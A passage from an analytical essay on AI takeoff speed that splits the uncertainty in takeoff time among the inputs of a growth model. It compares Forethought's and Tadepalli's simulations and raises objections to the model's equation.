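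At the other extreme, the fastest possible takeoff depends partly on high returns but mostly on a fast start. With a doubling time of 1.1 months, an f of 32 and an r of 3.6, 20 doublings take about a week. Lowering r to 1 would lengthen this to about three weeks, and lowering f to 2 instead would lengthen it to nearly four months.

### Asking about a deadline

Policymakers may care less about the exact length of takeoff than about whether it takes less than a year. The variance in that yes-or-no answer divides differently among the inputs. With the same inputs and 20 doublings in the number of AI workers, takeoff finishes within a year in about 65% of the draws. Learning r would remove 54% of the variance in the answer, learning f 11%, and learning τ only 5%.

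These shares add up to 70%. The other 30% comes from interactions between inputs, which were absent when the output was ln T. For example, at r = 0.4 takeoff lasts more than a year whatever the values of τ and f, but at r = 1 it can last more or less than a year depending on both. So τ can have a low first-order share on a yes-or-no question and still decide the outcome in some cases.

Forethought's published results also concern deadlines, but they measure the distance in years of past AI progress. Its Monte Carlo simulation gave these probabilities:

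| Amount of past AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Forethought advises readers to take at most one significant figure seriously. Every run used a past doubling time of 3 months, so the percentages also leave out the uncertainty in τ. Forethought varied the inputs together and didn't divide the variance among them, but a simple calculation suggests which inputs matter for each column.

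In this model, three years of AI progress means six years of software progress. If the pace after full automation stayed constant, fitting six years of software progress into one would need an f of at least 6, and 60% of Forethought's log-uniform range for f is above that. Ten years of AI progress would need an f of at least 20, and 17% of the range is above that. These figures are close to the published 57% and 18%, even though the calculation leaves out r. Part of the match must be luck, since runs that speed up and runs that slow down roughly offset each other. But the match suggests that the headline results depend heavily on the range for f, which is largely a judgement.

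The four-month results depend on acceleration. Ten years of AI progress in four months requires software progress at 60 times the old pace, and f never exceeds 32. Every run that reaches this pace must therefore keep r above 1 long enough to roughly double its initial speed or more. Three years of progress in four months would require an f of at least 18 at a constant pace. Only 21% of the range for f is that high, but the published figure for this result is 41%, so about half of the runs that reach it must have sped up.

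Forethought also tried a variant in which AI's contribution builds up gradually before full automation. Because that simulation starts earlier, it raises the median r from 1.2 to 1.7 and moves the ceiling on software further away. The chance of three years' progress in one year rises only from 57% to 59%, but the chance of ten years' progress rises from 18% to 32%. Higher returns explain only part of these changes, because the gradual build-up also affects the results. Still, the difference between the two increases fits the simple calculation, in which a high f is often enough for the smaller amount of progress, while the larger amount usually also needs sustained acceleration.

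If distance is measured in years and r is independent of τ, τ accounts for almost none of the spread. In the earlier example of three years of software progress, with r at 1.2, τ contributes a variance of about 0.004, compared with 0.64 for f.

At r = 0.4, going from the slowest past pace in Ho's range to the fastest lengthens takeoff from 6 months to 12 years, but at r = 1.2 it shortens takeoff slightly. These opposite effects nearly cancel when averaged over the range for r, so the first-order share for τ is less than 1%. That share doesn't reflect how much τ matters when returns are low, but the total-order index would, because it includes interactions between inputs.

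### When the measured rate also determines r

All the shares so far are based on drawing the inputs independently. In the earlier calculations, however, a higher measured rate of software progress both shortens τ and raises r, so learning the rate would resolve some of the uncertainty attributed to r in the tables.

Suppose r is exactly proportional to the measured rate, equals Forethought's 1.2 when that rate is fourfold a year, and has no other uncertainty. The only separate inputs are then the measured rate and f. For 20 doublings, the variance due to the measured rate rises from 0.25 to 1.45, which is 69% of the new total. For 10 doublings, it rises to 0.71, or 52%. The measured rate changes from the smallest source of variance to the largest, although Ho's range stays the same.

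That is an upper bound on the effect, because researchers are also unsure how fast research effort has grown and how much to adjust r for fixed computation. It is more realistic to keep the overall uncertainty in r about as large as Forethought's and divide it among these sources. The variance of ln r across Forethought's range is 0.40, and the measured rate would account for 0.25 of that, with 0.15 left for everything else. For 20 doublings, the measured rate still accounts for more than half of the variance in takeoff time. The total spread also grows a little, because slow software progress and low returns now tend to occur together.

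In October 2026, Tadepalli published a similar breakdown for whether progress would accelerate at all. Tadepalli drew random values for six inputs 200,000 times and checked whether the returns to both efficiency and capability were above 1. Both were above 1 in 49% of the draws, though Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability. Progress accelerated in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

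Learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. Learning how fast research input has grown would remove 11%, and learning every input except efficiency progress would remove 24%. The remaining 31% comes from how efficiency progress combines with the other inputs.

This seems to be the opposite of the 9% share for τ because Tadepalli's simulation calculates r by dividing the measured rate of efficiency progress by the growth rate of research input. Under Tadepalli's assumptions, the logarithm of the measured rate has a variance of 0.16 and the logarithm of the growth rate of research input has a variance of 0.03. The measured rate therefore accounts for about 85% of the uncertainty in this ratio, before the condition on capability adds more. Had Tadepalli drawn r directly from a range, as Forethought does, the same uncertainty about software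 progress would have been attributed to r.

Tadepalli's ranking is only as reliable as its interval for efficiency progress. The interval is centred on 2.5× a year and extends to about 7.5×, which excludes Ho's best guess of 10×. At 10×, with research input growing as Tadepalli assumes, r would be about 2.7 instead of 1.07. Part of this difference arises because Tadepalli is trying to measure the computation needed to run a model of given ability, whereas Ho estimates the computation needed to train one.

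The interval may also be too narrow. Tadepalli combined four estimates, from 1.09× to 3.2× a year, by averaging their margins of error. That leaves out the disagreement between the estimates, much of which comes from the lowest one. Including this disagreement would make efficiency progress even more uncertain relative to the other inputs, so 45% may be too low.

τ and f are probably not independent either. If a recent measurement of τ is short because AI already helps researchers, less of the initial speed-up remains. Short doubling times then go with low values of the remaining f. These partly offset each other in τ / f, so together they contribute less to the spread than the sum of their separate variances.

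### Uncertainty about the equation

A variance calculation divides only the spread that the equation produces, so it leaves out uncertainty about the equation itself. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have tested such models against growth of a few percent a year, far slower than an intelligence explosion. Ord shows that a small change to the equation can change the kind of growth it predicts. If the rate of improvement is proportional to A × log A, where A is the capability of AI, growth is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time. The usual equation, which raises A to a fixed power, cannot produce this kind of growth.

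Ord's minimum time for each pass around the feedback loop would change how much of the spread each uncertainty accounts for. If every doubling took at least a week, 20 doublings would take at least 4.6 months. About 41% of the draws behind the 20-doubling calculation finish sooner than that, the fastest in a week. The minimum would lengthen all of these, and for the very fastest draws, small changes in τ, f or r would no longer affect the result. Takeoff time would depend on how quickly developers could put an improvement into use, an input for which Forethought's main model has no range.
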